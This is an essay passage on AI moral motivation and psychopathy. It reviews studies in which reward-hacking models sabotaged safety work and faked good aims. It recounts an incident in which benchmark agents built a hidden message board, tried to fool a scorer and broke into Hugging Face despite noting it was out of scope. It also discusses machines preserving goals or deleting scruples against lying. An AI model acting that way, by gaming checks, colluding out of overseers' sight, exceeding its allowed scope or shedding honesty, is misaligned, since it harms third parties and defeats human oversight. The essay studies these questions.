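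Betley's team chose the flawed code themselves. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether the same thing could happen in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), they studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might make a program exit before the tests can fail. The researchers told a pretrained model about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the tricks worked on them.

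Once the model hacked regularly, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When it worked as a programming assistant on safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved faking good aims. Ordinary training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

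When the instructions described hacking as acceptable in that setting, the model still hacked, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with Betley's classroom examples, the same act led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere when it broke no rule. The models appear to generalise from what an act implies about the person who would do it, and they can only have learnt those implications from human writing. This links traits in language models in a way that has nothing to do with brains. If villains in the training text are usually both callous and reckless, a model that becomes callous may also become reckless because it is imitating them, but it may become careful if they are usually cunning.

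### Whether altered models keep their abilities

These models come close to a test of Railton's hypothesis, which would change an agent's moral conduct and then check for a loss of general ability. Betley's team counted only coherent answers as misaligned, so the model could still write sensible replies. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice and similar material in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers remained coherent. But a model could stay coherent and still lose much of its skill at mathematics or planning. The Anthropic model's attempts at sabotage are slightly better evidence of general ability, because the model had to understand a body of code to see how to undermine it.

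In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI made a more exact comparison, though in the opposite direction. It tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the training that made it a well-behaved assistant. The average score was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after. The training hardly affected the scores, which is evidence that this kind of ability doesn't depend closely on good conduct. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and exams, like IQ tests, don't measure the shared, open-ended problem-solving that matters most to Railton's hypothesis.

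Timing limits all of these comparisons. Byrnes thinks that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. If so, altering a model afterwards is like the surgery E.V.R. had as an adult, and it cannot show whether a model needs moral concern to acquire those abilities. The equivalent of an injury in infancy would be pretraining a model on text that contains no concern for others. Such text is hard to imagine, because so much of what people write expresses that concern.

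The evidence so far suggests that a model can keep using its abilities after its behavior has become worse. It does not show whether a model could have learned the same abilities from the writings of psychopaths.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The researchers in these experiments altered their models on purpose, but in July 2026, models that nobody had designed to misbehave attacked a real company during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own task, which was to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into this way.

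*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and did not intend to release.

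OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. One agent with an impossible task improvised a message board inside a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly.

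The agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found working passwords for the site exposed on the internet and later found a way to make its servers release private files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they got into private databases and took control of some of the company's machines. The scorer they were trying to fool did not exist, because OpenAI had never set up a check on how agents obtained their flags. Any agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

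Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time. It found that 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer, 89 an interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 a wish to help other agents. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. The reasons also come from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, which may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

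### Three ways to read the attack

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds but continued anyway. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did. This looks like indifference, because the agents could classify the act correctly, as high-scoring prisoners did in the sorting experiment, but the classification rarely changed what they did.

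But ethical concerns did sometimes change what the agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to keep away. Another went on with the attack but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it saw "huge ethical risks". A third thought of emailing the owner of a dataset from an account on a hacked system, and asked the message board for permission. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the third agent dropped the idea. Wholly indifferent agents would have had no reason to hold back unless they feared detection, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans.

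The agents were also generous to one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Cotra (2026), in her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls this "peer altruism" and notes that the agents did not leave the work to others. Some of the agents had little to lose. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" because it thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway. One researcher observed that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their generosity may have been a trained habit.

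If the generosity was real, the agents do not fit Byrnes's description of a ruthless sociopath. He told one reader that the term does not apply to someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies. The attack is also relevant to Railton's claim that building a community takes a different ability from exploiting one. The agents built something like a community, with divided labour, rules for stopping one another and, eventually, signatures to prove who had written a message. At the same time they were exploiting Hugging Face, a company outside that community, and whatever concern they had for one another gave it almost no protection.

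A commenter on Cotra's post prefers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Much of the evidence fits this. The model was unusually persistent, many agents had impossible tasks, and they mostly evaded the immediate obstacle. Their persistence resembles that of psychopaths in Newman's account, who miss signs that they should stop, except that these agents noticed the signs and wrote them down. Persistence at their own tasks cannot explain why some agents gave up those tasks to help the others, unless their goal had widened to beating the scorer for all the agents.

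The agents also showed poor judgment. They attacked a company to defeat a check that did not exist, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help. The investigators could not discover why some agents hoped that Hugging Face might host their target programs. The agents used very little evidence to predict when their computers would reset, and their predictions were wrong. They treated the message board as an authority that could give permission, like new employees who assume that whatever their colleagues do must be allowed.

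Correcting the agents' mistake about the scorer would probably have removed the main reason for the attack. It would not have made them honest, because they could still have submitted flags they had calculated, which their instructions prohibited. Poor judgment therefore better explains why they chose to attack Hugging Face than why they were willing to cheat.

Persistence and poor judgment together largely explain how the agents arrived at Hugging Face's servers. They do not explain why so many continued after writing that they had no right to be there. To explain that, we also have to suppose that harm to an outsider had little influence on their decisions, at least in a setting where hacking was the task and everyone else was joining in. Experiments could distinguish between these three explanations. If agents with solvable tasks, correct information about the scorer and an easy way to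 report problems still attacked third parties, indifference would be the best explanation. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

It is also unknown how far the agents' indifference would have gone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a rogue one that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. It also asks whether such an AI would have killed a researcher who was about to discover the hack. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. Its findings may also be too favourable to the agents, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view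 of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

### Whether a trained character would last

Most people who use language models find them polite and fairly scrupulous, and some of Byrnes's critics expect later, more capable models to stay that way. One critic in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that character training would survive the further learning a very capable system needs, but is more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes agrees that current language models are not ruthless, but he doubts that their good character could survive if they kept learning new things without limit.

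To explain why, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Our ancestors invented science and industry from a similar position, without textbooks. To do the same, he argues, the models would have to store new knowledge in their weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learnt, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate, so the selection would have to depend on what works, which amounts to an objective. As learning continued, more and more of what the models knew would come from pursuing that objective, until what they had absorbed from human text hardly mattered.

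The critic replies that developers could keep training the model's character as it learns. Suppose pretraining counts as 1 unit of learning and all of it supports good character. After 99 more units of learning from success alone, only 1 per cent of the total supports good character, and the share keeps falling towards zero. If 5 per cent of every new unit is character training, the share is about 6 per cent after 99 units and never falls below 5. The dilution Byrnes describes is therefore unlimited only if no later training supports good character, though a given share of training need not have a proportional influence on behaviour.

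The critic adds that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often strengthens those values. Someone who pursues a promotion to support her family may notice that the extra hours are harming the family, and change course. A model could likewise check what it is about to learn against its existing character.

Byrnes answers that character training depends on pretraining. When a model writes that it will be honest, it tends to write honestly afterward because human text usually continues that way. If everyone who had ever promised to be honest had immediately lied, the same training would produce a liar. He sees less reason to expect the method to work the further a model moves from human text. If developers instead had a fixed model judge the changing one, Byrnes expects that strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, while weak training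 would lose its influence as the model drifted.

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence for each side. Training on a few thousand examples of flawed code, or learning to cheat at programming, worsened the conduct of models trained on an enormous amount of text by decent people, so good character can be fragile even without centuries of new learning. But training on a few hundred harmless examples restored it, which suggests that a small amount of continuing character training might do a lot to maintain it. Byrnes could reply that the restored models were still close to human text, and that he expects the remedy to fail only when models are no longer close to it.

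Another reader doubts that ruthlessness would succeed. He says that if he pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could, he would fail badly in the long run, because people read one another well and maintaining two stories takes effort. Overseers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks two stories are easy to maintain, since anyone can discuss the plot of a television programme and then its actors. He thinks lying is emotionally draining for most people, but wouldn't be for an agent without the emotions. He also warns that if developers used evidence from inside a model to train away its bad intentions, they might teach it to hide them.

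Byrnes has described three results that could confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and got something that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its chain of thought was unrecognisable as any language. He might be confused if researchers found that trained models regularly produced results that the pretrained model would essentially never have reached, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers. He adds that being confused would not necessarily change his mind, because he might find an explanation.

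The critics in that discussion did not name a comparable test, but their position implies one. It would count against their view if a model that kept receiving good character training became steadily more willing to deceive and exploit people as it learnt more on its own. A single lapse would not be enough, because they expect only that good character will usually prevail.

The Hugging Face agents meet neither side's conditions. Their chains of thought were clipped and sometimes obscure, and Wijk and colleagues were unsure what parts of them meant, but they were still recognisably English. The agents also accumulated knowledge over a few days in messages, rather than over centuries in their weights, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model. Byrnes believes that language models are incapable of the open-ended learning he describes. If he is right, a decisive test may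 be a long way off, because a language model that stays decent will not refute his prediction about the different kind of system he expects to replace it.

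## Whether greater intelligence would supply a missing moral motive

A machine that lacked a moral motive might still acquire one if becoming more intelligent led it to care about others. The fourth step of the argument from psychopaths is that moral motivation does not become necessary at higher levels of intelligence. Evidence from psychopaths cannot confirm that step, because no psychopath is far more intelligent than the cleverest ordinary people.

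History seems to offer some evidence that greater intelligence does supply a moral motive. In a short summary of his article, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, although Werner Heisenberg stayed. But many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. The others presumably cared about people before they became physicists. Their intelligence may have helped them see what that concern required, including that they should oppose Nazism, but it could not have done this for someone who didn't care about people.

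### An agent that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims in these senses, but deny that together they show AI could destroy humanity. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals, as humans do, and change the bad ones. Even someone whose parents raised her to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether counting them was worth doing.

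Müller and Cannon doubt the reply that a machine needs only instrumental intelligence to be dangerous. An ordinary chess program looks for good moves and has no information about the rest of the world. To threaten anyone, it would have to think beyond the game and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it would play better if it controlled the electricity supply. An adult playing chess with a small child also thinks beyond the game when she decides that an enjoyable afternoon matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon find any line between these thoughts arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can worry about its off switch should be unable to think that some things matter more than winning.

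A machine that could outwit people in every field would have to understand promises, rights and blame, because these explain so much of what people do. It is therefore fair to object to anyone who imagines a superintelligence too stupid to think about ethics. A chess program's goal of winning even gives it a reason to think about its off switch, since it can't win if it is switched off. But an adult who lets a child win at chess does so because she already cares about the child, and nothing in the goal of winning would give a machine that concern.

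### Why the ability to revise a goal gives no motive to revise it

Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent papers on ethics. The thesis implies only that the machine might not care about the answers. Such a machine could probably reconsider its goal, but it would also need a motive to change it. If it wants only paperclips, only the prospect of more paperclips can motivate it, and giving up the goal would normally mean fewer. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep that desire.

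Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes how a machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Its present goal usually scores higher by that standard.

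Häggström also explains why a Go program might never conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them. A superintelligence can consider any thought that a human can, but it should accept only true ones. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is false, so a program that reasons well will reject it. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program can accept that killing everyone would be worse and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

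The accountant could go through the same process. She might seriously consider an honest life and compare it with her present one by how much money each would bring her. She would then have reflected on her goals, as Müller and Cannon expect of an intelligent agent, and she would still continue the fraud.

Agents usually try to preserve their final goals, a tendency Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity", but he lists several reasons an agent might change one. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, if they can verify that it has this goal. It might simplify a goal that takes too much memory to store. It might also change its goals because it already wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

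Häggström also imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

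*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that such cases affect differently. On the strong version, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The paperclip maker's capture counts against the strong version only. (Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms are different, because they concern how easily an agent could be designed.)

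These exceptions could give a machine real moral motives. If it needed human partners who could inspect its goals, it might make itself honest to win their trust. But it would have no such reason if it could manage without partners or falsely convince them that it had changed.

### Moral truths that motivate

A more ambitious argument is that a superintelligence would discover that its goal was wrong, and that this discovery would itself motivate it to change course. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) considers this among four challenges to the standard theory of advanced AI's motivations and finds all four far from conclusive. In a later article, he calls the assumptions the argument needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent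 that learns them must act on them. If all three assumptions hold, the paperclip maker will learn that killing everyone is wrong and will stop.

Häggström doubts that all of this is true, and only a minority of specialists in metaethics favour both moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and internalism. In the survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

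Many internalists also hold views too weak to support the argument. Some claim only that moral judgement brings "at least a minimal motivation", in the words of *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), and a machine could have a minimal motive to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips. Others say that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

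Dung grants his opponents the strongest version of their premise, that sincere moral judgement always motivates, but denies that intelligence guarantees such judgement. He can therefore resist the argument that a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and so would want to do it, because this knowledge would motivate it only if it involved a sincere moral judgement.

He supports this with the example of the unmoved teacher of moral philosophy, whose existence strong internalists accept. They say she either uses moral words without meaning them or does not fully have the concepts. Either way, her words lack the usual connection to motivation, and more intelligence would not supply it. The same would be true of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and kept killing.

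A moral realist could object that this machine would not be superintelligent in every respect. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, and knowing them requires sincere moral judgement, then a machine that never makes such judgements lacks a whole field of knowledge. This may be correct, but it offers little protection, because the machine could still predict exactly what people would call wrong and how they would respond, which is all it would need to deceive them.

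Häggström's version avoids Dung's reply because it assumes that any sufficiently intelligent agent will learn moral truths and that learning them will compel it to act. But this assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and neither realism nor ordinary internalism implies it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful about realism, but she also distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it. A free agent can know a moral law and still break it, which is impossible with a physical law. She therefore thinks objective moral truths would give humans and machines only "a decent chance" of agreeing.

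Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for humans. Häggström refers to Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if morality required us to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a machine that acted on this requirement would have strong reasons to turn them into something that produced it more efficiently.

Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance of being true should reduce her estimate of the danger by at most about a fifth.

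### People who change their aims

Dung's account of motivation fits the paperclip maker better than it fits people, who give up careers, religions and feuds and often believe they are better for it. In reply, Dung can point to his comparison of final goals with basic drives such as breathing and eating. His argument about reinforcement learning also suggests that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals depend partly on reasoning.

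The comparison with breathing defends the thesis, but its consequences are hard to accept. If only basic drives count as final goals, a mother does not love her child for his own sake, and the accountant loves money only as a means to something else. Most of what we admire or fear in people would then be open to revision. The second answer is better, but it applies only to machines whose training fixes their goals in this way.

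Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about final goals. People do not know what theirs are, if they have any, so they try different ones and are easily influenced. Bostrom also suggests that we let our values drift because we do not know precisely what they are. A superintelligence with a clear goal would not have this uncertainty. For Häggström, the nearest human equivalent to such a machine is a drug addict who steals his elderly mother's welfare money to pay for his next dose.

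This explanation assumes that a machine would have a single clear goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker could not recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its mind. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it presupposes that machines can have stable final goals. Current language models may not have such goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to complete their tasks, fool a scorer and, in some cases, help one another, and it is hard to say which of these aims was final.

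Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that any superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal meant. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

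Petersen then considers an objection derived from Hume. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learnt nothing. Petersen answers that an agent can aim for coherence, adjusting its vague goals, specific aims and beliefs until they fit together and treating all of them as open to revision. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we can say either that his values changed or that he discovered what he had wanted all along. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two.

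Uncertainty about its goal could restrain a machine. Suppose it can use up all the world's resources to make 1,000 paperclips, leaving nobody to use them, or spare people and make 600. It thinks there is a probability *p* that every clip counts, and a probability 1 − *p* that only clips someone can use count. The first plan is worth 1,000*p* clips on average and the second is worth 600, so the machine will spare people if *p* is below 0.6. But it would spare them only because they can use paperclips, and it would have no reason to care whether they were happy. Designers would also need to give it a way to judge which readings of its goal are likely, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to do this.

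Coherence does rule out some strange goals. Petersen doubts that Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could plan flawlessly, and uses Street's version of the example to show why. A woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. The accountant has no such conflict, because she wants money every day of the week.

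Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, because a thoroughly coherent Caligula seems possible. He therefore adds beliefs that he expects every superintelligence to hold, and begins from the idea that a coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. Even if it does, cooperating with future selves, who usually share the planner's goals, is much easier than caring about strangers who want something else.

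An agent trying to make its values more coherent also has to start from the values it already has. In Dickens's story, Scrooge had loved his sister and been engaged to be married before he came to care mostly about money, so he had old affections to recover when the first ghost reminded him of both. An agent with a faint concern for others might likewise give that concern more weight if it fitted well with its other goals, or might drop it if it kept getting in their way. If the agent had never had any such concern, reflection would have nothing to strengthen.

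Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful picture in which an agent's goal is a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always ends at the true morality under the Tall Order. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, with the starting point determining which one the agent reaches. Designers would then need to start a machine close enough to a good resting place.

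### What treatment changes in psychopaths

Treating psychopaths provides some evidence of whether callous agents can come to care about others. Treatment might change an offender's incentives so that he gains more by behaving well, improve skills such as controlling his temper or recognising what other people feel, or increase his concern for others. Only increased concern would supply a missing moral motive.

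The best-known warning about treatment comes from a 1992 study by Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier of a therapeutic community in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Patients spent long hours in intensive group sessions and provided much of one another's treatment. After release, psychopaths who had been through the programme were more likely to commit violent offences than similar psychopaths who had not. Other patients did better with the programme than without it.

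Rice and her colleagues suggested that the programme had taught everyone to understand feelings and get on with people, and that most patients used these skills to live better lives while psychopaths used them to exploit others. If this is correct, the programme improved the psychopaths' social skills without increasing their concern for others. The programme is also relevant to Müller and Cannon's argument, because its group sessions encouraged the men to examine their own conduct, and the psychopaths among them did not become safer.

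However, the study's design was weak. The researchers compared treated and untreated men retrospectively and did not assign them to treatment at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the records did not show. The programme was also coercive, and few hospitals would now allow some of its methods, so we can learn little from it about what better treatment could achieve.

Michael Caldwell and his colleagues later reported better results from an intensive programme for violent young offenders in Wisconsin. The programme rewarded good behaviour quickly and kept working with boys whom other institutions had found unmanageable. Boys with strong psychopathic traits committed fewer violent offences after release than similar boys from ordinary juvenile institutions. Sinnott-Armstrong says Caldwell found a successful way to treat some psychopaths, but also says this kind of programme reduces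 harm without curing anyone.

Caldwell's study did not assign boys to treatment at random either, although the researchers tried to correct for this statistically. Since the programme relied heavily on rewards, it may mainly have taught the boys that cooperation pays. But the institution's rewards ended when the boys left, so a lasting improvement suggests that they had also acquired new habits or skills, or perhaps some concern for others. Researchers cannot tell which from records of later offences, but they could learn more by observing how treated boys behave when they could cheat someone with no risk of getting caught.

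Neither programme made its participants more intelligent, so these studies do not directly test whether intelligence brings concern for others. Their results suggest that a callous person's conduct can become much better or much worse without clear evidence that his concern has changed. Similarly, someone who saw a machine behave better as it became more capable could not be sure that it had become more concerned for others.

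### A pill that removes concern for others

Greater intelligence might also lead an agent to remove its own moral motive, if it saw its concern for others as a handicap. Sekatskaya imagines a superintelligence that has acquired a human-friendly moral sense from human text, from training, or from finding that cooperation works. Once it can rewrite itself, it can choose whether to keep this moral sense, and might delete it to take control from humans.

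To explain why it might refuse, Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies and might even make us enjoy killing them. Someone offers us a reward for taking the pill, and we know we would suffer no bad consequences. She thinks we would refuse, because we care about babies now and can see what we would do to them afterwards.

Goal-content integrity can also protect a good goal. Suppose an honest accountant could commit a fraud that would raise her welfare by 10 points and reduce the pensioners' by 20. She weights their welfare and her own equally, at 0.5 each, so she values the fraud at 5 − 10 = −5 and does not commit it. If she took the pill, she would commit the fraud, so by her present values the pill is also worth −5 and she refuses it. The dishonest accountant, who gives the pensioners' welfare no weight, would likewise refuse a pill that made her compassionate,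 because she would lose the 10 points.

The example also shows that refusal can depend on how much an agent cares. If someone offered the honest accountant 12 points to take the pill, she would value the result at 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1 and accept. If she gave the pensioners' welfare a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2, she would refuse any offer below 70 points. Sekatskaya expects us to refuse whatever the reward, which requires either a very strong concern or one we will not trade for anything.

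She sets two main conditions for a superintelligence to refuse. It must be a free agent that can begin actions for itself, respond to reasons and keep a stable character. Its moral sense must also be part of its core identity, so that it wholeheartedly identifies with human-friendly values and does not merely obey them. In addition, it must be able to develop its own character from within, and people must accept it as an agent.

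The obvious objection is that the second condition assumes the moral sense is already secure. A machine that wholeheartedly identifies with its concern for people will want to keep that concern, but the worry was that a machine might not identify with it in this way. Sekatskaya answers that agents of any kind might share values such as autonomy and creativity. A machine that valued its own autonomy could appreciate that ours has value for us, and so respect it, while expecting respect in return. But the dishonest accountant knows that the pensioners value their savings, as she values hers, and she still does not respect theirs. And a machine that respected us only in return for our respect might stop once it no longer needed our respect.

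The freedom to develop from within could also weaken a moral sense gradually. An honest accountant might borrow from a client's account for a day to cover an emergency, then for a week, and then with no definite plan to repay the money. Each step could seem consistent with her character at the time, although she would have rejected the last one at the beginning. A superintelligence might foresee where such steps lead better than she does, but it would have to notice them while it still cared, and it would need some control over its own changes. The models that Betley's team trained on insecure code had no control over the training that made them worse.

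Finally, concern for others might be a reason to take part of the pill. A machine that cared about people might decide that pity slowed it down in emergencies, or that its scruples would let a ruthless rival defeat it. It would keep its wish to benefit people, because otherwise it would have no reason to use its new efficiency for them. But it might delete its reluctance to lie to them.
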